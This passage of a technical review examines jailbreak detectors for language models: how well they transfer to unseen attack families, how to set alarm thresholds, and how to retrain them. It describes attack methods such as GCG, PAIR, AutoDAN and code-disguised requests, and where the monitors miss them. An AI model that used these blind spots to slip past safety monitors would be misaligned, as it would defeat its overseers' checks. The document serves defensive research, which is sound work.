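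Candogan and colleagues group GCG with the adaptive attack as gradient-based attacks, group PAIR with PAP as attacks written by a language model, and put AutoDAN in a third group. They conclude that the type of attack in the training data matters more than the specific attack. Results from the versions trained on a single attack support this, since the two transfers within a group reached 70.88% and 84.00%, while the best transfer between groups, from PAIR to the adaptive attack, reached 46.20%.

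However, two transfers are not much evidence, and one of them relies on the 25 PAP prompts. Some of the other results don't fit a simple division into groups. SPD detected 34% of GCG prompts after training on PAIR, but only 5.33% of PAIR prompts after training on GCG. Adding PAIR prompts to the GCG training data raised the detection rate for the adaptive attack from 70.88% to 92.41%, although PAIR belongs to a different group. This may be because the adaptive attack's template is ordinary written text, like a PAIR prompt.

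SPD detected no AutoDAN prompts when trained on GCG, and no GCG prompts when trained on AutoDAN. This is the most surprising result for any pair of attacks, because GCG and AutoDAN both optimise for an affirmative opening. That shared target could explain why SPD detects both so well when its training data includes them, but if it left the same pattern in the output probabilities, training on one attack should help SPD detect the other.

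### What the fixed threshold hides

The table gives no false-alarm rates for the different training sets, so the versions of SPD may differ in how readily they flag prompts. Adding GCG examples to the PAIR training set reduced the number of PAIR prompts detected from 124 to 106 out of 150. The new examples may have made SPD worse at recognising PAIR, or only less likely to flag prompts in general.

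Suppose the version trained on PAIR alone flags 15% of benign prompts, and the version trained on both PAIR and GCG flags 5%. If the developer raised the PAIR-only version's threshold until it also flagged 5% of benign prompts, it might detect only 65% of PAIR prompts, compared with 71% for the other version. In that case, adding GCG to the training data would have improved the detector.

The zeros are hard to interpret for the same reason. AutoDAN prompts may score just below the GCG-trained version's threshold, in which case lowering it slightly would catch many of them, or they may score lower than ordinary questions. With all four main attacks in its training data, SPD flags about 12% of benign prompts on Vicuna. If the GCG-trained version had a similar false-alarm rate and treated AutoDAN prompts like ordinary questions, it would flag about 48 of the 400, but it flagged none. An AUROC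 for each combination would distinguish these cases.

Candogan and colleagues do not consider the dependence on training data a major disadvantage, because retraining SPD takes seconds and a few examples of a new attack can be enough. On Llama 2, with one training example of each attack, SPD detected 96.6% of attacks on average and flagged 0.3% of benign prompts. On Vicuna, with five examples of each, it detected 88.0% of attacks but flagged 22.4% of benign prompts, about twice as many as with the full training set. However, retraining cannot help against a new attack until somebody has collected examples of it.

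### Predicting success on held-out attacks

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested their detectors on the harder task of predicting whether an attack would succeed. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and also included the unmodified requests, for a total of 10,800 jailbreak attempts. The HarmBench classifier judged the replies of five open models. Kumar and Ahuja's comparison of first words apparently used the same collection of attempts.

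The detectors were three probes that read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, averaged over the layers, so they made their predictions before the model wrote anything. The linear probe was a logistic regression. The two non-linear probes were a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a small transformer.

For known attacks, the researchers balanced successes and failures and tested the probes on a random fifth of the data. They then held out each of the ten most successful attacks in turn. The ranges below cover the average accuracy of the three probes.

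| Model | Accuracy, known attacks | Accuracy, held-out attacks | Success rate of the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 70–77% | 47–61% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86–88% | 55–62% | 40% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81–83% | 55–64% | 14% |
| Ministral 8B | 87–89% | 74–79% | Over 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79–81% | 41–51% | Over 60% |

The paper compares the held-out results with random guessing, but some of them look worse next to a rule that always predicts the more common outcome. The held-out sets were apparently not balanced, because each attack has 300 prompts, which is the full number of requests. On Llama 3.2, no attack succeeded more than 14% of the time, so always predicting failure would have been right at least 86% of the time. The probes were right only 55% to 64% of the time, so they must have predicted success far too often. On Ministral, always predicting success would have worked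 well for the strongest attacks, which may be part of the reason its results look better.

Accuracy also depends on the cut-off between predicted success and failure. A probe that scored every prompt in a new attack too high could still rank the successful ones above the failed ones. The probes' yes-or-no predictions did not generalize to the held-out attacks, but testing whether their rankings did would require computing AUROC within each held-out attack.

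### Do different attacks share a mechanism?

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. They add that there may be universal features their probes cannot find.

They also tested whether the features that the probes use affect the models' behaviour. As each model answered 100 plain harmful requests, they changed its middle-layer hidden states in the direction that a probe associated with jailbreak success or failure. They kept the changes small enough that scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, barely changed. Without any change to the hidden states, the models complied with 21.0% of the requests on average. Changes guided by the MLP probe raised this to 41.0% or lowered it to 4.8%, while changes guided by the linear probe raised it to 27.8% or lowered it to 15.2%.

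The MLP probe therefore seems to have found something that influences compliance. The requests contained no attack, so this influence is not specific to one attack method, which is some evidence for a shared mechanism. But the training data also included plain requests, and changing a feature can alter a model's behaviour even if most attacks do not work through that feature.

The researchers take the MLP's stronger effect as evidence that the relevant features are non-linear, but which probe has the stronger effect depends on the set-up. When they trained the probes on a single layer and dropped the MMLU constraint, the linear probe had the larger effect in both directions, with compliance rates of 33.4% and 13.2%, compared with 22.0% and 16.2% for the MLP.

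### ALERT

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alert*, trained a detector to separate plain harmful requests from harmless ones, without using any jailbreaks, then tested whether it still recognised harmful requests inside jailbreaks. The detector uses activations from the model's fourth layer, so it can flag a prompt before the model has finished processing it.

Each layer of the model contains a feed-forward block, which computes two sets of values from its input x and multiplies them element by element:

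$$h = c \odot g, \qquad c = W_c\,x, \qquad g = \sigma(W_g\,x)$$

The paper calls c the context features and g the gating features. The W's are learned weights, and σ is an activation function. Multiplying the two sets of features can shrink a useful difference between harmless and harmful requests. For example, if a gating value is 0.2 for harmless requests and 1.0 for harmful ones, but the matching context value is 0.05 for both, the products are only 0.01 and 0.05. ALERT therefore uses a separate classifier for each set and averages their outputs.

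It also reduces the influence of unusual tokens, such as those in a jailbreak template. ALERT stores an average feature vector for harmless prompts and another for harmful prompts, and gives less weight to tokens that are far from these averages. The weight of token i relative to one average, $v$, is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{-\lVert t_i - v\rVert}}{\sum_k e^{-\lVert t_k - v\rVert}}$$

where $t_i$ is the token's feature vector. With three tokens at distances 1, 1 and 4, the weights are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, so the unusual token has almost no effect. ALERT uses the mean of the weights for the two averages.

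The tests used AutoDAN, an optimisation-based adaptive attack, and CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as coding tasks. The paper reports accuracy and F1, but these figures and the sizes of the test sets imply the following rates, pooled over three benchmarks:

| Model | AutoDAN detected | Adaptive attack detected | CodeChameleon detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 6% |
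| Vicuna 7B | 87% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 11% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 8% |

Each detection rate is based on about 208 prompts and each false-alarm rate on about 207. The pooled figures obscure one poor result, on Vicuna with the XSTest benchmark, where ALERT detected only 26 of 40 AutoDAN prompts and wrongly flagged 11 of 39 harmless prompts.

These are strong results for a detector trained without jailbreaks, but they do not show that ALERT can predict success. ALERT counts every jailbreak of a harmful request as a positive, whether or not the model complies. The harmless test prompts resemble the harmful requests in topic and structure, which is a good control, but none uses an attack format. ALERT might therefore flag a harmless request placed in a jailbreak template or a coding puzzle. TLO's early-stop rule had a 46% false-alarm rate on such prompts.

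The test was also not fully held out. The developers chose the fourth layer partly using AutoDAN prompts built from XSTest, and they compared feature types using jailbreaks of AdvBench requests. Both benchmarks appear in the final test. The choice of layer can't have helped much in detecting AutoDAN, though, as it was still the hardest of the three attacks to detect.

The choice of features made the biggest difference to accuracy. On AutoDAN prompts from AdvBench with Llama 3, a classifier that read the fourth layer's ordinary hidden states was 49.0% accurate and detected no attacks. Reading the gating and context features instead raised its accuracy to 93.8%, and weighting the tokens raised it to 97.6%. So when a probe fails on new attacks, as in Kirch and colleagues' study, that is weak evidence that the model contains no signal shared across attacks.

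### Transfers between datasets

A detector called JDPI reads only text and uses nothing from the protected model. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, start with a sentence encoder, which turns a text into a vector. They fine-tune it so that harmful texts end up close together and far from benign ones. They then cluster each class and store the centres of the clusters as prototypes. The score for a new text depends on its distance to the nearest harmful prototype, $d_h$, and the nearest benign one, $d_b$:

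$$p = \frac{e^{-d_h/T}}{e^{-d_h/T}+e^{-d_b/T}}$$

With distances of 0.2 and 0.5, the score is 0.57 at a temperature of T = 1 and 0.95 at T = 0.1.

Qiu and Li trained JDPI on each of four datasets and tested it on the other three, which gives 12 transfers. They compared it with an ordinary classifier that used the same encoder. The table gives average error rates.

| Detector | Harmful texts missed, same dataset | False alarms, same dataset | Harmful texts missed, new dataset | False alarms, new dataset |
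|---|---|---|---|---|
| JDPI | 11.1% | 9.0% | 26.1% | 32.6% |
| Ordinary classifier | 7.6% | 9.2% | 16.7% | 47.3% |

On a new dataset, JDPI missed about a quarter of harmful texts and flagged about a third of benign ones. The paper describes it as more robust than the ordinary classifier because its average accuracy was 1.59 points higher. But the two detectors ranked the texts about equally well, with average AUROCs that differed by only 0.0055. They differed mainly because the ordinary classifier's threshold produced more false alarms and fewer misses.

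A threshold can also fail within one dataset. TomGibbs, one of the four, contains multi-turn attacks that use word-substitution ciphers. On complete prompts, the ordinary classifier flagged 10.7% of benign examples. Qiu and Li then applied the same threshold at each turn of a conversation and counted the conversation as blocked if any turn triggered an alarm. The classifier blocked every benign conversation, while JDPI, given all the user's messages so far, blocked 22.0%.

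The datasets differ in several ways, so the 12 transfers do not measure performance on unseen attack families. Two datasets contain single prompts, one contains multi-turn attacks, and BeaverTails contains questions with answers. BeaverTails labels also depend on the answer, so the same question can be labeled harmful in one example and benign in another. The error rates show how badly a detector can perform on a new dataset, but not how much of the error comes from new attacks.

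The test within TomGibbs measures generalisation to new goals. Qiu and Li kept all examples with the same goal together when splitting the data, so the training data included the attack procedure but not the test goals. On complete prompts, JDPI missed 9.9% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 11.0% of benign ones. The ordinary classifier missed only 1.2%, with about the same false-alarm rate. A detector can evidently handle new goals, but this test does not show whether it can handle new attack procedures.

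### Why the results disagree

ALERT's tests differ in almost every respect from those of SPD and Kirch and colleagues' probes, so ALERT's detection rates of over 99% do not necessarily contradict the other detectors' failures.

| Detector | What it predicts | What it reads | What its training leaves out | Negative examples in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPD | Attack presence | Probabilities of the first output tokens | Some attacks | Ordinary questions and instructions |
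| Kirch and colleagues' probes | Attack success | Hidden state at the end of the prompt | One attack method | Failed attempts with that method |
| ALERT | Request harm | Fourth-layer activations for the prompt | All jailbreaks | Harmless requests on similar topics |
| JDPI | The dataset's harm label | Text | The whole test dataset | The test dataset's benign examples |

ALERT's results probably differ from those of the probes mainly because the prediction targets differ, so both can be correct. Suppose a new attack turns 300 harmful requests into jailbreak attempts, and 42 of them succeed. A detector that flags all 300 is always right about whether the request is harmful, but right only 14% of the time about whether the jailbreak succeeds.

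The studies also define an unseen attack differently. Candogan and colleagues use broad groups of attacks, while Kirch and colleagues count each method separately, even though some are very similar. For example, they include two versions of prefix injection, which asks the model to begin with a harmless phrase. Holding out one method can therefore leave a similar one in the training data. This should have made the probes' task easier if only the type of attack mattered, but they still did poorly. Similar attacks may look alike to a detector that checks whether an attack is present without sharing the features that determine which attempts succeed.

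Unfamiliar benign data can make a detector look better or worse. SPD was trained without computer code, and on Vicuna it flagged 67.6% of benign coding prompts. Adding 200 coding examples to its training data cut this to 8.6%. Without them, SPD would probably have flagged many attacks written as code simply because they contained code. On Llama 2, it flagged only 0.2% of the same benign prompts without the extra examples, so the problem also depends on the target model.

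None of these comparisons on unseen attacks or datasets uses the same false-alarm rate for every detector. A low detection rate may therefore mean that a detector cannot recognise the new attacks, or only that its threshold is wrong for them.

### What the other detectors reveal about early outputs

SPD's transfer results are the most direct evidence of how well first-token detection works on unseen attacks. ProbGuard's test on six attacks adds little because ProbGuard also takes the prompt as input, so its detections could have been based on the harmful request.

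Lin and colleagues, who developed ALERT, also tested FJD, a detector from Chen and colleagues that adds an instruction to the prompt and reads the output logits. FJD's average accuracy was 75.8% on Llama 3, 50.8% on Vicuna and 55.6% on Mistral, compared with about 50% for guessing. Lin and colleagues set FJD's threshold using plain harmful requests, to match ALERT's training conditions. Models usually refuse these requests but often answer jailbreaks, so the threshold may have suited FJD badly. FJD did not work well under these conditions, but the logits may contain more information than its accuracy suggests.

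Results from detectors that read internal states only partly apply to detectors that read early outputs. The final hidden state produces the first token's probabilities, so it contains all the information in them, but it can also contain information that has no visible effect on the most likely tokens. If a detector succeeds on internal states, the model represents something useful, but a detector that sees only the output may not be able to read it.

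The unsuccessful result from Kirch and colleagues does not rule out early detection, because they averaged the hidden states over all layers, which may blur what the final layer contains. SPD also reads five positions, and the later ones depend on words the model has already written.

ALERT's success is even weaker evidence about detection from first tokens. Its fourth-layer features probably reflect the subject of the request, long before the model's reply is determined. If a fluent prompt leads the model to treat a harmful request as acceptable, the subject may still be detectable in the fourth layer even though the reply opens like any ordinary answer. JDPI's results are less relevant still because its encoder is separate from the protected model, though its threshold problems could affect any detector.

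Candogan and colleagues compared input types more directly on Vicuna by training one classifier on the prompt text, one on hidden states and one on first-token probabilities (SPD itself). The training data included 185 PAIR prompts but only five PAP prompts, so PAP was close to an unseen attack from a known family.

| Input | PAIR detected | PAP detected | False alarms, instructions | False alarms, factual questions |
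|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | 59.3% | 0% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Hidden states | 90.8% | 64.0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| First-token probabilities | 79.3% | 84.0% | 12.5% | 11.7% |

The text classifier caught some PAIR prompts but none of the 25 PAP prompts, while SPD caught 21 of the PAP prompts. SPD had also detected 84% of PAP prompts after training on PAIR alone, so the five PAP examples probably contributed little. The first tokens therefore seem to reveal a similarity between the two attacks that the text classifier missed. Some of SPD's lead over the other classifiers may come from its looser threshold, since it also raised far more false alarms. The hidden-state classifier did better on PAIR and raised almost no false alarms, so it may be better for operators with access to the model's internals.

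## Setting the alarm threshold and updating the detector in use

On Vicuna, SPD detected about 94% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 12% of benign prompts. At those rates, most flagged prompts would be benign in a service where attacks are rare, even though the same rates can look acceptable in a test where attacks are common.

### How many alarms are right

Suppose a service handles one million conversations and 0.1% of them contain a successful jailbreak. That makes 1,000 jailbreaks and 999,000 other conversations. At SPD's rates, the detector would raise 940 correct alarms and 119,880 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be right. In general, the share of alarms that are right (the precision, P) is

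$$P = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

where π is the share of conversations that contain a successful jailbreak, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 940 | 119,880 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 940 | 9,990 | 8.6% |
| 0.1% | 940 | 999 | 48% |
| 0.01% | 940 | 100 | 90% |

The table holds the detection rate at 94%, which is optimistic because a stricter threshold also misses more attacks. If the detection rate fell to 60% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 38% of alarms would be correct. This share also depends on how common jailbreaks are. If only 0.01% of conversations contained one, a detector with a 94% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate would be correct in 8.6% of its alarms.

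Some of the false alarms may be failed jailbreaks, which matter less to an operator. Suppose 5,000 of the other conversations contain failed attempts and the detector flags 90% of them, along with 0.1% of the remaining 994,000. Only 15% of its alarms would then be successful jailbreaks, but 85% would be jailbreak attempts, successful or not.

Setting a threshold for a 0.1% false-alarm rate requires many benign prompts. With 1,000 benign prompts, a single prompt determines the threshold. With 10,000, ten score above the threshold, and the true false-alarm rate could still be between about 0.05% and 0.18%.

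### Monitors that score every token

False alarms add up when a monitor scores every token. With a false-alarm rate of f per token and independent errors, the chance of at least one in a harmless reply of N tokens is

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

At the false-alarm rate of 39% per reply found earlier for f = 0.1% and N = 500, the monitor would wrongly flag about 390,000 of the 999,000 other conversations if each had one reply. To lower that rate to 0.1%, the monitor could wrongly flag only about two tokens in a million.

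Real errors cluster, so this formula is a poor way to choose a threshold. A better method is to run the monitor on complete benign replies, record the highest score in each, and set the threshold so that 0.1% of these highest scores exceed it. For a rule that needs two high scores in a row, the developer would take the lower score of each adjacent pair and record the highest of these lower scores in each reply. This method does not assume that errors are independent, but the benign replies should match the lengths of replies in the service. The false-alarm rate per conversation also grows with the number of replies, reaching up to 1% for ten replies with a 0.1% rate each.

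### What to do after an alarm

How many false alarms a service can tolerate depends on what each one costs.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Effect on a real jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the reply | A user with a harmless request gets no answer | The user sees only the text before the alarm |
| Regenerate the reply | A delay and the cost of another reply | The new reply may also be harmful |
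| Send it to a slower classifier | A delay and one run of the classifier | The reply stops if the classifier agrees |
| Log it for review | A reviewer's time | The user receives the harmful reply |

Regenerating a flagged reply gives the attacker another attempt. Suppose an attack produces a harmful reply 90% of the time, and the detector catches 90% of harmful replies and never flags safe ones. If the service stops flagged replies, 9% of attacks succeed. If it regenerates once and then stops, 16% succeed. If it keeps regenerating until a reply passes, 47% succeed, because each new harmful reply is another chance for the detector to miss. These figures assume that misses are independent. A service that regenerates should therefore limit the number of attempts or give the model a safer instruction before the next one.

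Logging alarms doesn't interrupt harmless users, but someone has to read the logs. At three minutes per alarm, the 120,820 alarms at a 12% false-alarm rate would take about 6,000 hours to review, compared with 97 hours for the 1,939 alarms at 0.1%. Logging also doesn't prevent harm. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) argues that responding after the fact works best when each failure does little damage, for example because misuse takes a long series of exchanges. It may be inadequate when a single reply can cause serious harm.

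### A cheap first stage

A slower classifier makes a high false-alarm rate from the early detector more tolerable. Suppose the detector uses 1 unit of compute per conversation and the classifier uses 100. Suppose also that the classifier detects 95% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 0.5% of other conversations, and that its errors are independent of the detector's.

| Set-up | Jailbreaks stopped | Other conversations stopped | Share of stops that are right | Cost in units |
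|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early detector alone | 940 | 119,880 | 0.8% | 1 million |
| Slower classifier alone | 950 | 4,995 | 16% | 100 million |
| Early detector, then classifier | 893 | 599 | 60% | 13.1 million |

The two stages together use 13% as much compute as running the classifier on everything, and they stop far fewer harmless conversations. However, they miss 57 more jailbreaks than the classifier alone.

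If the operator wants to stop at most 0.1% of other conversations, the early detector can have a false-alarm rate of up to 20%, since the classifier would clear 99.5% of those false alarms. The budget may set a lower limit. To keep the total cost below 10 million units, the early detector could flag no more than 9% of conversations.

The assumption of independent errors is optimistic, because a harmless question about explosives might trigger both stages. In the worst case, the early detector would also flag all 4,995 of the classifier's false alarms, and only 15% of stops would be right. The operator should therefore measure the second stage on conversations the first stage has flagged, instead of multiplying two separately measured rates.

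### How fast a fixed detector degrades

A threshold that works at launch may stop working as attackers change their prompts. *JailbreaksOverTime* measures this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. The benign prompts come from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from online forums, and the researchers labelled them by hand.

The other 3,000 partly simulate how attacks spread. The researchers took 76 templates from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. For each day, they drew ten templates, favoring either those with the most votes or those gaining votes fastest, and put a different harmful request into nearly every one. The dataset therefore tracks template popularity, and many later attacks reuse templates from earlier months.

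The detector was a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B that read only the prompt. After it was trained on the first month's data, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. With the threshold set for 0.1% false alarms, the detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period and 94.5% in the last month without retraining.

Weekly retraining raised the overall figure to 99.7%, with or without new human labels. Without them, the detector labelled each week's new prompts itself, and the researchers retrained it on all the data collected so far, treating its labels as correct.

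Self-labelling worked because the attacks changed slowly, and it depended on having enough human-labelled data at the start. With only one week of such data, the self-trained detector could not reach a 0.1% false-alarm rate. At 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining, 95.6% with monthly retraining and 95.5% with retraining every two months. The fixed detector also caught 95.5%.

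More limited retraining could even lower the detection rate. Retraining on only the half of the data the detector was least certain about gave a detection rate of 97.8% at a 1% false-alarm rate, slightly below the fixed detector's 98.0%. Retraining only the last layer, using labels the detector generated itself, lowered the rate from 96.4% to 95.6%.

None of this helps much with a new attack family, because a detector that misses an attack will label it benign and then learn from that label. Of the attacks that produced harmful replies, the retrained detector caught only 14% from GCG and 10% from AutoDAN, two families that were not in the dataset.

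### Finding new attacks by their effects

The same researchers built another detector, called active monitoring, that looks at what a prompt does. It works in three steps:

1. A moderation classifier checks the model's reply, and the process continues only if the reply looks harmful.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it.
3. The monitor inserts ten other harmful requests into that surrounding text, one at a time, and runs each resulting prompt on a small model. It reports a jailbreak if the replies contain at least five different types of harm.

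The ten requests cover different types of harm so that the monitor can recognise a reusable jailbreak. If a long role-play prompt makes the model ignore the inserted request and repeat its original answer, all ten replies contain the same type of harm and the monitor doesn't report the prompt.

This design is also staged. The moderation classifier wrongly flagged about 1.1% of harmless replies in the researchers' tests. At that rate, the monitor would generate an average of about 0.11 test replies per harmless conversation, instead of ten without the classifier.

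Active monitoring detected 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies, with 1% false alarms. On the unseen attacks, it was much better than the retrained detector:

| Attack | Prompts | Produced a harmful reply | Caught by retrained detector | Caught by active monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 1,200 | 74% | 14% | 79% |
| AutoDAN | 1,600 | 77% | 10% | 51% |

The last two columns count only attacks that produced a harmful reply. The researchers attribute the remaining misses to the second step, which has trouble separating the request from partly nonsensical text. The method also misses jailbreaks that work for only one request.

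Active monitoring is better suited to finding examples for human analysts than to blocking replies. Running it on everything the retrained detector had not flagged raised the detection rate from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.1%. In the example of one million conversations, it would catch one more jailbreak and raise about 1,000 more false alarms. It would catch far more jailbreaks per false alarm during an outbreak of a new attack family that the ordinary detector mostly misses.

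### Conformal calibration

Another way to notice a new family is to test whether recent attacks still resemble the known ones. Conformal calibration does this by comparing a new score with scores from known examples. Suppose a developer has 19 calibration prompts from one known attack and measures how far each is from that attack's typical prompt. For a new prompt x with distance S(x), the conformal p-value is

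$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge S(x)\}}{n+1}$$

Here n is the number of calibration prompts, and the count is how many of them are at least as far away as the new prompt. If nine of the 19 are, p = 10/20 = 0.5, and the new prompt looks typical. If none are, p = 1/20 = 0.05, and it looks unusual.

The method assumes that the new prompt and the calibration prompts are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new prompt is then equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks, so the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%, whatever the distribution of the distances.

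A new attack source breaks this assumption because its prompts come from a different distribution. If a developer sets a threshold that is guaranteed to catch 95% of known attacks, that guarantee does not extend to new ones. A threshold calibrated on benign prompts keeps its false-alarm guarantee when a new attack appears, but loses it when benign traffic changes, as happened with the thresholds set on Dolly in *Beyond AUROC*.

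### Detecting unseen jailbreak sources

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the broken assumption as the signal. It defines a source as an attack method applied to a particular model. The detector reads the model's hidden state for each attack prompt and computes a p-value against every known source. It then converts each p-value to evidence, −log p, which is larger when the prompt looks less like that source.

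One unusual prompt can occur by chance, so the detector, Persist-3, averages the evidence against each known source over the last ten prompts. It then takes the lowest average, which belongs to the source that fits best. If this average stays above a threshold for three steps in a row, Persist-3 raises an alarm.

An invented example with two known sources and only three prompts shows the idea:

| Recent prompts | p-values against A | p-values against B | Average evidence against A | Average evidence against B | Lowest |
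|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From source A | 0.50, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.71 | 3.00 | 0.71 |
| From a new source | 0.05, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 2.76 | 3.00 | 2.76 |

Only the new source would exceed a threshold of 2.39, which is close to the value used in some of the paper's experiments. A detector that raised an alarm whenever any single known source fitted badly would also have flagged the prompts from source A.

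The main study used four models and eleven attack methods, holding out one method at a time. Each test stream had 1,000 attack prompts. Some streams stayed with one known source, and the others switched source halfway. Persist-3 detected the switch to an unseen source in 45.8% of streams, and SR-DKW, a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream, detected it in 64.8%. Neither raised an alarm in any of the 1,835 streams that stayed with one known source. The detection rate rose with the unseen source's distance from the nearest known source, with a correlation of 0.98.

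Qian and colleagues also tested what these alarms add to two existing guardrails, MTK and the prompt classifier Prompt Guard 2. They used Llama 2 with ten held-out sources and five random seeds, for 50 combinations. Each stream had 40 prompts from a known source and 40 from a held-out one. After an alarm, the system escalated every later prompt, and the researchers counted escalated attacks as blocked.

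| Guardrail | Successful attacks blocked, alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

For every 100 extra prompts escalated in these streams, the monitors caught five to eight more attacks that had originally succeeded. These gains do not prove that recognising new sources helped, because escalating more prompts can only raise the number blocked. The paper acknowledges that it did not compare the monitors with another trigger calibrated to the same alarm rates.

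The larger problem for an operator is that every prompt in these streams was an attack, so the low alarm rates were measured on known attacks, not on prompts from ordinary users. If 0.1% of conversations were attacks, ten attack prompts would be spread over about 10,000 conversations, and the operator would first have to find them with a detector that might miss the new source. Several attackers using different methods at once would also mix their prompts. When the stream switched between known sources every five prompts, Persist-3 raised an alarm in 61% of streams, although none contained a new source.

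The calculation could use first-token probabilities instead of hidden states, but these experiments do not test whether new sources would stand out as clearly in those probabilities.

### Adding a family from a few examples

Analysts may have only a handful of examples of a newly found attack. Peng and colleagues studied this problem in 2024 with six kinds of attack, including PAIR, ciphers and a multi-turn attack. For each kind, a language model wrote up to 1,000 variants of the observed examples, using other harmful requests.

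They compared five ways to use these variants, and fine-tuning a classifier that reads the prompt worked best. After seeing one example of each attack, it cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on new prompts of the same kind and by 93.6% on altered versions, such as Morse code after training on other ciphers. The researchers reset the threshold to keep the original refusal rate, so the classifier did not improve simply by blocking more prompts. The average attack success rate over both kinds of test was 12% without variants and about 1.3% with 1,000 variants per attack.

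A later system, *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), automates more of the process. It uses a small classifier that flags prompts far from its training data and then updates a small share of its weights. The classifier reached its best defence against a new attack after a median of two update steps, and it kept a median F1 of 85% on its original kind of data. However, if a new type of harmful request is written in ordinary language, the classifier may not flag it, and then the update never starts.

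Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, observed this failure when they compared AdaptiveGuard with SESG, the update system that the security company Sangfor uses for its own guardrail. AdaptiveGuard never adapted to two new categories of misinformation. SESG relies on staff to confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples. It then works as follows:

1. Language models generate about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a new jailbreak format, the harmless half puts harmless requests in that format.
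2. The system keeps every example that the current guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, and a sample of the easy ones.
3. It retrains the guardrail from the base model on the examples from all threats so far.
4. It releases the new version only if F1 on the new threat is at least 95% and F1 on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than 5 points.

An update with SESG took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours with the company's manual method. Over two months, SESG handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, where the models that generate examples are weak.

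The published results cover six threats, added one at a time. The table shows the guardrail's F1 on each.

| Threat, in order of addition | Original version | Just before its own update | Just after | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7% | 72.7% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| Territorial misinformation | 21.6% | 24.6% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Physical-harm misinformation | 61.0% | 70.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
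| Help with gambling | 52.4% | 60.0% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| Role-play | 84.1% | 87.3% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0% | 68.7% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

Training on earlier threats helped only a little with later ones. Five earlier updates raised F1 on mathematical notation by about 11 points, and the update that covered mathematical notation added another 28. The guardrail also kept nearly all of its performance on earlier threats, probably because each version trains on all the earlier examples.

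These results come from the company and its academic partners, and the six main test sets come mostly from the company's own traffic. The final version also scored between 92% and 97% on three sets of attacks rebuilt from other researchers' methods, which is better evidence that the gains extend beyond that traffic. But a high F1 can still mean too many false alarms. One update gave a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 1.5% on gambling. At those rates, only 6% of alarms would be correct in the example of one million conversations, although ordinary traffic may be easier to classify than the benign prompts in this test.

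All three systems classify text, but for a detector that reads first tokens, the developer also has to run each generated variant on the protected model and judge the full reply. If 40% of the variants succeed, 1,000 positive examples require 2,500 variants. The 1,500 that fail are useful as negatives for a detector of attack success. SPD's false alarms on harmless code showed that harmless requests in the new format are just as necessary.

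### What to retest after an update

After each update, the detector needs retesting on every old attack family, including those that look nothing like the new one. Adding GCG examples to SPD's training data made SPD worse at detecting PAIR, although the two kinds of prompt have little in common. The developer should first reset the threshold on fresh benign prompts, then measure the detection rate for each family at that threshold.

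SESG's 5-point limit applies only to the drop from one version to the next, so the result for an attack family could fall from 96% to 91%, then 86%, then 81%, and every version would pass. Also comparing each new version with the best earlier result for that family would prevent this.

Small test sets make such limits hard to apply. Suppose that, on 100 old attacks, an updated detector misses 8 that the previous version caught and catches 3 that it missed. The detection rate falls by 5 percentage points, but if the update made no real difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 23% of the time. A larger test set would show whether the loss is real.

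The developer also needs to repeat the benign tests with ordinary conversations, code, harmless questions that sound dangerous, and harmless requests in every attack format. Tests on the new family should use base requests and variants that the developer did not use to generate training data. Estimating performance on the next new attack requires another held-out family.

The same full set of tests is needed when the protected model changes, even if the detector does not. New safety training, a different system prompt or a different temperature can change the first-token probabilities, and therefore the detector's scores for both attacks and harmless requests.
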